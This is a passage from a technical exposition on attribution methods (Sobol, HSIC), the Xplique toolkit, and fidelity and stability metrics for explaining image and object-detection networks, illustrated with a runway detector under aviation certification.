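The final map shows the total indices. Variance has no sign, so a region that lowers the runway score can appear as important as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed version, which takes each region's sign from an occlusion test. In their slides on the *Xplique* toolkit, Fel, Hervier and colleagues write "No Baseline" beside the Sobol method. This is misleading for the default masks, which fade each region towards a value somebody has to choose.

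The 2021 comparisons used image networks that were standard at the time. In one test, a method scored a point when the pixel it rated most important fell inside the box people had drawn around an object. On the Pascal VOC photographs with ResNet50, the Sobol method scored 89.6 percent, RISE 86.4 and Grad-CAM 90.4. Always pointing at the centre of the picture would have scored 69.6. One explanation took 6.4 seconds with Sobol, 13.2 with RISE and 0.015 with Grad-CAM. Sobol, a black-box method, was therefore competitive with Grad-CAM on accuracy but hundreds of times slower.

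A second test used the Deletion metric, which measures how quickly the model's score falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed (lower is better). The Sobol method did better than RISE on all four networks but worse than Integrated Gradients on three of them. The total index also did better than the first-order index (0.121 against 0.170 on ResNet50V2), which suggests that interactions between regions matter in real networks too.

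The opposite metric, Insertion, adds pixels to a blank image. RISE was far ahead on it, scoring 0.546 against 0.370 (higher is better). Fel and colleagues reported this in an appendix and argued that Insertion tests the model on images too far from the original. The argument is reasonable, but it favours their own method.

Sobol also performed worse than plain occlusion on film reviews, where the features were words. Its masks removed half the words on average, often including several that supported the verdict. When Fel and colleagues removed only 5 percent of the words, Sobol matched occlusion. The amount a method hides therefore affects what it measures, and an amount that suits photographs may not suit text.

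### The HSIC method

Most of the Sobol method's computation goes into the C⁽ⁱ⁾ tables, because every region needs its own. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) avoided these tables in *Making Sense of Dependence* by replacing variance with a measure of statistical dependence. Each cell of their 7 × 7 masks is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and the baseline is black. A region is unimportant if knowing whether it was visible doesn't help predict the output.

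The measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC. It relies on two *kernels*, functions that score how similar two values are. One kernel, k, compares mask values, and the other, l, compares outputs. If (m, y) and (m′, y′) are the mask value and output from two independent runs, then

HSIC = E[k(m, m′) l(y, y′)] + E[k(m, m′)] E[l(y, y′)] − 2E[E′[k(m, m′)] E′[l(y, y′)]]

where E′ averages over the second run only. Roughly, the formula checks whether runs that treated the region alike also produced similar outputs. For suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if mask and output are completely independent. It can therefore detect relationships that do not show up in the average output, such as a region that makes the score more erratic without raising or lowering it.

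For the product, a kernel that gives 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones is enough. HSIC then compares how often each combination of mask and output occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent. "x₁ visible and output 1" occurs 1/4 of the time, but would occur 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the time under independence. The gap is 1/8, and the other three combinations have gaps of the same size. Squaring the four gaps and adding them gives 1/16 for x₁, and the same for x₂. Unlike a Sobol index, this value is not a share of a total and is useful only for comparing regions.

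To estimate HSIC from p runs, Novello and colleagues put the similarities between masks into a p × p table K and those between outputs into another table L:

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / (p − 1)²

H is a fixed table that subtracts the averages. Only K changes from region to region, and building it requires no new model calls, so the same p calls serve every region. For an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√p, HSIC needs p calls and the Sobol estimator needs p(d + 2), which is 51 times as many on a 7 × 7 grid. The reduction in calls was smaller in practice because the Sobol method had worked with N = 32. The faster HSIC setting used 764 calls, compared with 3,936 for Sobol, and ran about five times as fast.

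Although HSIC is more efficient, it can miss inputs that affect the output only in combination with others, as Novello and colleagues describe in an appendix. Suppose the output is 1 only when x₁ is on and exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is on. Knowing x₂ alone doesn't help predict the output, so its HSIC is zero, and the same is true of x₃. A heatmap of these scores would show both regions as unimportant, although the model depends on them. With 0/1 masks, the total Sobol index would be 2/3 for all three inputs.

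Novello and colleagues address this with a kernel that lets them isolate the effect of a pair by subtracting the HSIC of each region alone from the HSIC of the two together. In a photograph of a puma, the left and right whiskers scored 9.2 as a pair, while the most important single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They chose the pictures by hand because not every image shows significant interactions. The ordinary HSIC heatmap does not include these pair scores, so an engineer has to compute and inspect them separately.

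Their tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures gave the following results for ResNet50:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.386 | 1.02 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.124 | 0.497 | 0.13 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| HSIC, 764 calls | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
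| HSIC, 1,536 calls | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |

HSIC had the best Deletion score and RISE the best Insertion score. On μFidelity, the leading methods were too close to separate, given the error bars. HSIC's speed advantage over RISE is the most solid result here. The comparison with Sobol is less certain, because all eight of Sobol's Deletion and Insertion scores, across four networks, match the 2021 scores to three decimals, although the earlier tests used 2,000 images. Novello and colleagues may have copied the old scores instead of running the method again.

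They also tested HSIC on an object detector, YOLOv4, which is closer to the runway case. A detector returns a box, a confidence that the box contains something, and a probability for each class, but the method needs a single number to explain. This is usually a score for how well the boxes found in the masked image match the original box in position and class. HSIC took 34 seconds per image, against 155 for the detector version of RISE and 192 for Kernel SHAP. It scored better than both on two metrics and worse on Deletion. In one picture, the detector had labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the corner of the image. The maps from the other two methods were blurry and did not reveal the cause. This is only one example, but engineers would want the same help diagnosing errors involving a taxiway.

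### Why correct methods disagree

A second small function makes the comparison more telling. Let g = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 1 if either input is 1, like a detector that can manage with the markings or the edges alone. At the same point (1, 1) with baseline 0, each input receives these scores:

| Method | f: needs both inputs | g: needs either input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | 0 |
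| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME (equal weights, constant term) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| RISE | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sobol, first-order (0/1 masks) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sobol, total (0/1 masks) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| HSIC (equal-or-not kernels) | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Every number is correct. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one input, and that effect differs between the two functions. Shapley values divide the output between the inputs, and an equal split is right in both cases. The Sobol indices show that the inputs interact, but not whether the model needs both or can use either. That difference matters a lot to a safety engineer, because only the second detector would tolerate worn markings.

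Disagreement between two heatmaps therefore does not prove that either is wrong, and agreement can be accidental. The gradient and occlusion give the same scores throughout the table, but for the product at the point (2, 3), the gradients are 3 and 2, while occlusion gives 6 for both inputs.

The toolkit slides advise users to "always use multiple methods". This is good advice if the user knows what each method measures, but it creates a risk for certification, because an applicant with a dozen legitimate methods could pick whichever heatmap looks most reassuring. An authority could prevent this by asking the applicant to fix the method, baseline, grid, type of mask and number of model calls before seeing any results.

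### Xplique

Xplique is the open-source toolkit that collects these methods. Fel started it as a side project during his doctorate at ANITI, when he also worked for the railway company SNCF. Members of the DEEL team, mainly Lucas Hervier and Antonin Poché, then helped him extend it. Fel, Hervier and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Xplique*, a short workshop paper with 15 authors from ANITI, IRT Saint Exupéry, Brown University, SNCF and the engineering firm Scalian. The slides list certification among the reasons for needing explanations.

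The 2022 version of Xplique had three main modules. The attribution module included metrics for testing its heatmaps. The feature visualisation module generates an image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible, which gives an idea of what that part responds to. The third works with concepts. Hervier and Poché (2024) report that by April 2024 the developers had added the Sobol and HSIC methods, automatic concept extraction and support for further tasks. A later module explains a prediction by retrieving examples from a dataset, such as similar images or the nearest image with a different label.

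Xplique's page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists 16 attribution methods and one technique for improving gradient heatmaps. They cover images, time series and tabular data, and can be used for classification, regression, object detection and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel), but not every combination works. Grad-CAM, for example, is available for image classifiers but not for object detectors, so a team with a runway detector would have to use another method. The page lists the Sobol and HSIC methods as supporting all three image tasks, with support for time series and tabular data still in progress.

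The developers built Xplique for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A wrapper lets users apply most of the attribution methods and the metrics to models from PyTorch, the other major library, but Grad-CAM and three other methods work only with TensorFlow. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP also accept any function that takes inputs and returns scores, so they suit a component from a supplier.

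In September 2025 the package index listed Xplique 1.4.0 under the permissive MIT licence. The listing included a warning that some methods might fail with TensorFlow 2.16 and later, which switched to a new version of the Keras interface. The developers said they were working on a fix and recommended TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier. A company that puts Xplique heatmaps in a certification file would be wise to archive the exact versions of Xplique and TensorFlow it used, because an accident investigator may otherwise be unable to reproduce the heatmaps years later.

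Captum is the best-known counterpart for PyTorch and is probably the more natural choice for a team that works only in PyTorch. Xplique's particular strengths are the two Toulouse methods and the common interface between attributions, metrics and concepts, which lets a user compute a heatmap and score it in a few lines of code. Quantus is narrower and mainly provides metrics for evaluating explanations, including those produced by other tools.

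Xplique's table of supported data does not include text, although its developers planned in 2022 to adapt it for language. Researchers in Toulouse have since created a separate library for language models, Interpreto, which offers attribution and concept-based methods.

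## How fidelity and stability are measured

Fidelity, the match between an explanation and what the model computes, differs from *plausibility*, the match with what a person would expect to see. A heatmap that highlights the runway markings is plausible even if the detector relies on the taxiway. The pointing test from the previous section measures plausibility, because people drew the boxes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) notes that if a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a correct heatmap marks the road and loses points on such a test.

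Fidelity is also separate from accuracy. A badly trained detector still bases its wrong answers on something in the image, and a faithful heatmap shows what. Stability, a third property, is how little an explanation changes when the input, the training run or the settings change slightly. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable but would give engineers no information about how the detector works.

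Most fidelity metrics use the same idea as occlusion. If a heatmap correctly identifies the regions that matter, removing them should change the output.

### Deletion and Insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues gave Deletion and Insertion their names, although Fel points out that other researchers had already published similar metrics. Deletion works in four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap and rank the image's regions by importance.
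2. Replace the top-ranked region with the baseline and record the model's output.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image has the baseline value.
4. Plot the outputs against the fraction of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

After k removals, the output is

Deletion(k) = f(x with the k top-ranked features at the baseline)

A smaller area is better, because the output falls sooner if the heatmap has found regions that the model needs.

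Take an image with four equal regions: the runway's markings, a taxiway, the runway's edges and some grass. Map A ranks them in that order. The detector's score is 0.9 for the intact image and falls to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as the regions turn black one by one. Straight lines between these five points enclose an area of

¼ × (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1/2) = 0.375

Map B differs from Map A only in ranking the taxiway first and the markings second. Suppose the markings are nearly white and the taxiway nearly black. Painting the taxiway black hardly changes the picture, so the score falls only to 0.8 at the first step, and Map B looks worse. A white baseline hardly changes the markings but turns the taxiway into a bright patch.

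| Baseline | Map | Outputs after 0 to 4 removals | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A (markings first) | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Black | B (taxiway first) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.45 |
| White | A (markings first) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.45 |
| White | B (taxiway first) | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.35 |

Map A scores better with a black baseline and Map B with a white one, although the detector and both maps are the same. An applicant who chooses the baseline after seeing the heatmaps can therefore choose which map scores better. The problem is worse when the attribution method also uses a baseline, because a metric may favour methods that use the same baseline as it does. A cautious reviewer could ask for scores under several baselines and trust only the rankings that hold under all of them.

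Insertion runs the other way. It starts from the baseline image and restores the regions in order of importance, so a larger area is better:

Insertion(k) = f(baseline image with the k top-ranked features restored)

Petsiuk and colleagues used different baselines for Insertion and Deletion. They started Insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because restoring a region on a plain canvas gives it sharp edges, and the classifier may then classify an oval region as a balloon. The blurred start also gave every method a higher score. For Deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Novello and colleagues, whose HSIC results appear in the previous section, started Insertion from a black image, so their Insertion scores aren't comparable with those in the RISE paper.

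Novello and colleagues attribute RISE's lead on Insertion and HSIC's lead on Deletion to how sharp the heatmaps are. With a sharp heatmap, Deletion removes the most important spot at once, which improves its score. Insertion benefits from a more spread-out heatmap because it then restores useful surroundings along with that spot. In one series of tests, a finer grid improved Deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 and worsened Insertion from 0.402 to 0.340. They prefer Deletion because it stays closer to the real image, as the Sobol paper had argued, but Deletion still ends at a blank image.

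Neither metric has a fixed scale. In the previous section's example, the function f needs both of its inputs, while g can use either. The two inputs play identical parts in each function, so both possible rankings are equally correct and give the same Deletion score. As the inputs are deleted, f outputs 1, 0 and 0, an area of 0.25, while g outputs 1, 1 and 0, an area of 0.75. A rule that Deletion must stay below 0.3 would accept every explanation of f and reject every explanation of g, even though g represents the safer detector, which tolerates worn markings. Deletion scores are therefore useful for comparing heatmaps of one model on the same images, but a single pass mark for all models would make little sense.

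*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) computes Deletion and Insertion for object detectors from a similarity score, like the one HSIC needed for YOLOv4, instead of a class probability. For a runway detector, this score may fall because the box has shifted, even though the detector still reports a runway. Engineers would want to know about the shift, since the aircraft's computed position depends on the box, but the area under the curve doesn't distinguish a shift from a failure to detect the runway.

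### μFidelity

Deletion and Insertion use only the order of the regions. μFidelity also uses the size of the scores. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined it under the name "faithfulness". One draws many random sets S of k features, sets each to the baseline in turn, and checks whether the sets with high total scores are also the ones whose removal lowers the output most:

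μFidelity = Corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S , f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline) )

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, and the correlation is taken over the sets S. A perfect value is 1. Fel gives 20 percent of the features as a common set size, which leaves most of the image intact. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because testing every set is infeasible. There are about 8.2 billion ways to remove ten patches from an image of 49.

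A correlation ignores scale, so doubling every score in a heatmap leaves μFidelity unchanged. A related metric, Infidelity, does not ignore it. It subtracts a random change m from the image and takes the squared error between the drop that the scores predict and the drop that occurs:

Infidelity = E[(φ·m − (f(x) − f(x − m)))²]

Both metrics treat an explanation as a sum of separate contributions, which causes problems when the regions interact. Suppose a model computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with all four inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄, lowers the output by 1, while removing any other pair lowers it by 2. Each input belongs to one pair that lowers the output by 1 and two that lower it by 2, so no set of individual scores can predict which pairs have the larger effect. μFidelity over these pairs is zero for every heatmap with unequal scores, and undefined if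 the scores are all equal. A low value can therefore mean that the model combines its inputs in a way no heatmap can express, in which case a better attribution method would not raise it.

### Images the model has never seen

A detector's training photographs do not include runways with black squares across them, so its score may fall because the squares are unfamiliar rather than because they hide something it was using. Blurring and small removals, as in μFidelity, reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, because even a small square is unusual in a photograph.

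Removal metrics can also fail when removing parts of an image doesn't change the classifier's output. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, note that many classifiers have a catch-all class for anything that fits nowhere else, and an altered image from that class usually stays in it. For a runway detector, "no runway" is such a class. If the detector misses a real runway, blacking out parts of the image will rarely make it detect the runway, so these metrics would be least informative about the failures that worry a safety engineer most.

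Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in 2019 to keep unfamiliar inputs from distorting the measurement. Engineers blank out the top-ranked pixels in all the images, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy, then repeat the process with larger shares of the pixels. If accuracy falls sharply, the heatmaps had identified pixels with information that the task requires. The fall can't be due to the blank patches being unfamiliar, because the new network was trained on images that contain them.

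But the heatmaps explained the original network, not the new one. Suppose the original detector relies on the taxiway and the heatmaps correctly show this. Once the taxiways are removed from the training images, the new network learns to use the markings and does just as well. ROAR would then give correct heatmaps a poor score. It measures whether the highlighted pixels contain information that the other pixels lack, which is useful for comparing attribution methods in research, but an applicant for certification needs evidence about one fixed set of weights. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because each combination of method and share of removed pixels needs its own training run.

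### Why the metrics disagree

Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to fidelity metrics. These tests check, for example, whether a metric ranks attribution methods in the same order across images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recount that the two metrics tested were "unreliable at measuring saliency map fidelity", with scores that varied widely and depended on the baseline. Hedström and colleagues later assessed ten fidelity measures against their own set of conditions. Pixel Flipping, a close relative of Deletion that removes single pixels, performed best, though not perfectly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that the two assessments depend on different sets of conditions, which the reader has to accept first.

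Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this disagreement isn't measurement error. "Accurately represents the model's behaviour" leaves several choices open, and metrics that make different choices can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They prove this for Infidelity and two metrics that other researchers devised for text. Both of these start from a set R of features that the explanation marks as important:

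Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R visible), where lower is better

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed), where higher is better

A combination of the earlier functions shows how the conflict arises. Let h = ½g(x₁, x₂) + ½f(x₃, x₄), so half of the score needs either x₁ or x₂, and the other half needs both x₃ and x₄. With everything visible, h is 1. Compare an explanation that marks only x₁ with one that marks only x₃:

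| Marked feature | Output with only it visible | Sufficiency | Output without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sufficiency favours x₁ because x₁ can produce half of the score alone. Comprehensiveness favours x₃ because x₃ is irreplaceable, even though it can do nothing alone, whereas x₁ can be replaced. Both results are correct. Deletion in effect averages comprehensiveness along the ranking, and Insertion averages sufficiency. Since they measure different properties, their disagreement over RISE and HSIC is to be expected.

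Shanklin and colleagues break each metric down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the results. They want users to justify each choice by the purpose of the explanation. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The legal purpose of that notice supports some choices and leaves others open.

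The same exercise would be worthwhile for the runway detector. An engineer who fears that it will fail at an airfield without a taxiway needs to know whether the taxiway is necessary for a detection, which calls for a metric like comprehensiveness or Deletion. Grass would be a more realistic replacement for the taxiway than a black rectangle. An engineer who wants to know whether markings alone are enough for a detection needs sufficiency or Insertion. EASA's objective EXP-17 requires a "valid" explanation but doesn't specify either kind of metric.

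Shanklin and colleagues cite both DeepFaith and a study by Azzolin and colleagues, which doubted that faithfulness was a sensible design goal for graph neural networks. DeepFaith is a framework that brings together ten fidelity metrics and trains an explainer on them. This explainer should do well on those ten metrics, but because it was trained on them, its scores would be weaker evidence that it is faithful in any other sense.

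### Testing the metrics against a known explanation

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four fidelity metrics more directly. They trained decision trees, whose decision rules are visible, and gave the metrics the true explanation of each output. They reasoned that a good metric should give these explanations a perfect score.

The experiments used two synthetic datasets, each with 50,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The images showed circles, squares and crosses, and the tree had to predict a number that depended on how many of each there were. The first dataset had a black background, so blacking out pixels produced fairly normal images. The second had a photographed texture as its background, on which black patches stand out. The explanation consisted of the pixels the tree used to reach its answer, weighted by a standard measure of how useful each split was during training.

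| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation (μFidelity) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate (removes one region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation (similar to Deletion) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

No metric averaged a perfect score. Infidelity was especially erratic, ranging from 0 to 481 on individual images even with the black background. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current fidelity metrics are too unreliable for real use.

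The conclusion is a little too strong because it depends on what counts as the true explanation. The tree's path shows which pixels it examined, but the weights come from training and may not match the drop in output when a pixel turns black. If the tree examines a pixel that is already black, turning it black changes nothing. A score of 1 also isn't a natural maximum for Region Perturbation, since its area, like Deletion's, depends on how far the model's output can fall.

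*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that some models and inputs have more than one correct explanation in terms of features. For example, each input of the function g has a Shapley value of 1/2, but the smallest set of inputs that is sufficient for the output can be either input alone. A metric designed for one kind of explanation will give the other a lower score.

The comparison between backgrounds is more convincing. Both experiments used the same rule to extract the explanation, but μFidelity fell from 0.79 to 0.30 when the background changed from black to textured, which made black patches unusual. The trees also differed, so the background may not account for the whole fall. Still, real runway photographs are much more like the textured images than like shapes on a black canvas.

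### Stability under input noise

Stability metrics compare explanations with one another, so they need no baseline. Write φ(x) for the heatmap of image x, and let z be any image within a small distance of x. Fel describes a worst-case version and an average version:

worst case = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖

average = average value of ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖

Lower values mean greater stability in both measures. Xplique estimates the average by adding small random noise to the image, recomputing the heatmap and measuring its distance from the original. The user chooses the amount of noise and the distance measure. The result also depends on the heatmap's scale, because halving all the scores halves the distance. Bhatt and colleagues compare only neighbouring images that receive the same output, since an explanation should change when the output does.

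Even with this restriction, a faithful explanation can be unstable. Suppose a detector's score is the larger of x₁, the clarity of the markings, and x₂, the clarity of the edges. At (1.01, 1) the gradient is 1 for the markings and 0 for the edges, and at (1, 1.01) it is 0 for the markings and 1 for the edges. The output is 1.01 in both cases, but the heatmap changes 100 times as much as the input. Both heatmaps are correct, and the engineer can learn from the jump that the detector switches between the two features.

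Engineers can also improve stability without learning anything more about the model. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of a mixture of two heatmaps is no greater than the weighted average of their sensitivities. Mixing in a map that is the same for every input would therefore lower the sensitivity as far as one liked.

### Stability across training runs

*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux et al., 2020) changes the training data instead of the input. If a network has learned a general rule, such as recognising pandas by the black fur around their eyes, removing one panda image from the training set shouldn't change the explanation for that image. The paper's two scores are *mean generalizability* (MeGe) and *relative consistency* (ReCo).

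One stability test involves dividing the dataset into five folds and training five networks, each on a different four folds. Each image is therefore in the training data of four networks but not the fifth. For each image, the test compares the fifth network's heatmap with each of the other four. The distance between two heatmaps is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the rank correlation between their pixel scores. Because of the absolute value, the distance between a heatmap and its exact reverse is zero.

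The distances go into two groups. Group S⁼ contains the pairs in which both networks classified the image correctly, where the heatmaps ought to be similar. Group S≠ contains the pairs in which only one was correct, where they ought to differ, since the same evidence shouldn't support two different answers. Pairs in which both networks were wrong are left out. Then

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance in S⁼)

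ReCo = the largest value, over all thresholds t, of P(t) + N(t) − 1

P(t) is the share of distances up to t that belong to S⁼, and N(t) is the share of distances above t that belong to S≠. If S⁼ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and S≠ contains 0.3 and 0.7, the best threshold is 0.6. Three of the four distances up to 0.6 belong to S⁼, so P(t) is 0.75. Only one pair has a distance above 0.6, but it belongs to S≠, which is enough to make N(t) 1. ReCo is therefore 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75. Fel and colleagues intended ReCo to be independent of the networks' accuracy, but P(t) and N(t) both depend on how many pairs S⁼ and S≠ contain, and accuracy affects those numbers.

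The experiments covered 175 networks and four image sets: 50 ImageNet classes, small colour pictures from CIFAR-10, satellite images from EuroSAT, and clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. To check the scores, Fel and colleagues damaged some networks by adding noise to 5, 10 or 30 percent of their layers, and trained others with the same percentages of wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased. On ImageNet, μFidelity hardly changed, which confirms that a high fidelity score is not evidence of a good model. This is not a fault in μFidelity, since a heatmap can represent a damaged network faithfully.

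For CIFAR-10 they obtained these results. The first three columns are for ResNet-18, a standard image network:

| Method | μFidelity | MeGe | ReCo | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
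| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE had by far the highest μFidelity scores. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the MeGe scores of Integrated Gradients and gradient × input are inflated, because both methods multiply by the image, which is the same for all five networks. The published MeGe formula uses a distance of 1 − |ρ|, which can't exceed 1, so MeGe can't fall below 0.5. But the table contains MeGe values of 0.45 and 0.46. The calculation must have differed from the description, so anyone who wants to use MeGe as evidence should recompute it from the code.

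The last column concerns *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. ReCo rose for every method except Grad-CAM++, in several cases dramatically. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that engineers can improve explanations by choosing a different kind of network as well as a different attribution method. However, the 1-Lipschitz network was also much smaller than ResNet-18, with only three convolutional layers, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit. All the networks had an accuracy of about 78 percent, which was low for CIFAR-10 even in 2020. (The limit on output changes also makes it possible to prove how robust a network is, which is a different use of the same property.)

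An explanation can be stable across training runs without being faithful. If an attribution method traced the outlines of objects regardless of what the network computes, five networks would yield nearly identical heatmaps and an excellent MeGe, but none of the heatmaps would be faithful. Tests on randomised networks have shown that some real methods come close to this. Fel and colleagues therefore check fidelity first, then use their scores to choose among the methods that do well on it. On ImageNet, RISE and Grad-CAM had similar μFidelity (0.67 and 0.69), but RISE had the better ReCo (0.59 against 0.35), so they preferred RISE. On CIFAR-10, the same comparison favours Grad-CAM.

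An explanation can be both stable and faithful and still reveal that the detector has a bad reason for its answer. If taxiways appear in all five folds, all five runway detectors may learn to rely on them, and their heatmaps will all highlight the taxiway. Two detectors may also reach the same correct answers from different features, one from the markings and the other from the edges, so that faithful heatmaps differ and MeGe is low. An authority would mainly learn about the training process from such a result, because it shows that retraining on slightly different data can produce a detector that works differently. An applicant who updates an approved detector with new images would then have reason to repeat the analysis of its explanations, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

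## When an attribution does not reflect the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the tests on randomised networks mentioned in the previous section. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything it learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

### Randomising the weights

The main experiment used Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs. Adebayo and colleagues replaced its weights with random values in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the heatmaps after each step with the originals. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others unchanged, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify images of digits and clothing.

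Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly, but *Guided Backpropagation* hardly changed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back through the network, which makes the pictures much cleaner.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score changed little. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the image, so for a random linear model it returns a noisy copy of the image.

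In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of the training images. Such a network has memorised its answers and does no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each digit as positive evidence. A runway detector trained this way would have learned nothing about what runways look like, yet its heatmaps might outline them neatly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to pre-trained object detectors, the kind of network in the runway example.

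Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that part of the original result came from a bug, which had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. But when they randomised the last layer in their own runs, the maps still did not change. This finding is more damaging because the last layer turns the network's internal features into a decision.

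### Why some maps ignore the decision

Guided Backpropagation can reproduce an image without explaining anything, as a small network shows. The image has two pixels, x = (1, 0). Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and outputs it if it is positive, otherwise 0. Four units have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the network adds their outputs. Each also has a twin with the same weights, whose output the network subtracts, so the network outputs 0 for every image. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative gradients at the twins and returns (2, 0), which is the image multiplied by two.

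For this image, only the units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active, along with their twins. The plain gradient adds the weights of the units and subtracts those of the twins, which gives (0, 0). This is correct, since no pixel has any effect. Guided Backpropagation discards the twins because their signal is negative:

(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

The result is the image at double brightness. The active units have weights that point roughly the same way as the image, and with no negative terms to cancel them, those weights add up to a copy of it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves that in a random network with one hidden layer, the map approaches the image as the number of units grows. Nie and colleagues proved this for Guided Backpropagation in 2018, under stricter assumptions about the weights.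 The newer proof also covers several related methods.

In a convolutional network, an attribution map that copies the input looks more like a line drawing. Adebayo and colleagues showed why for the gradient of a network with a single convolutional layer, where a pixel's score depends only on which of the units around it are active. On a uniform stretch of asphalt, the same units are active everywhere, so all the pixels score alike. At the edge of the runway, different units are active, so the scores change. An edge detector produces very similar pictures without using a network.

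Sixt and colleagues explain a different failure in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (LRP). LRP starts with the score of one output and passes it back through the network, with each unit dividing its share among the units below according to what they contributed. A common variant counts only positive contributions. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70 percent of its share to the first unit below and 30 percent to the second, and the second passes on 40 and 60 percent. An explanation of "runway" starts with everything on the first unit, and an explanation of "taxiway" with everything on the second:

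| Layers passed | Shares for "runway" | Shares for "taxiway" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30 percent of what it was. After ten layers it is about six millionths of its original size, and the two heatmaps are practically identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices generally behave this way, approaching a matrix of rank 1 that sends every starting point in the same direction. Negative contributions can prevent this convergence.

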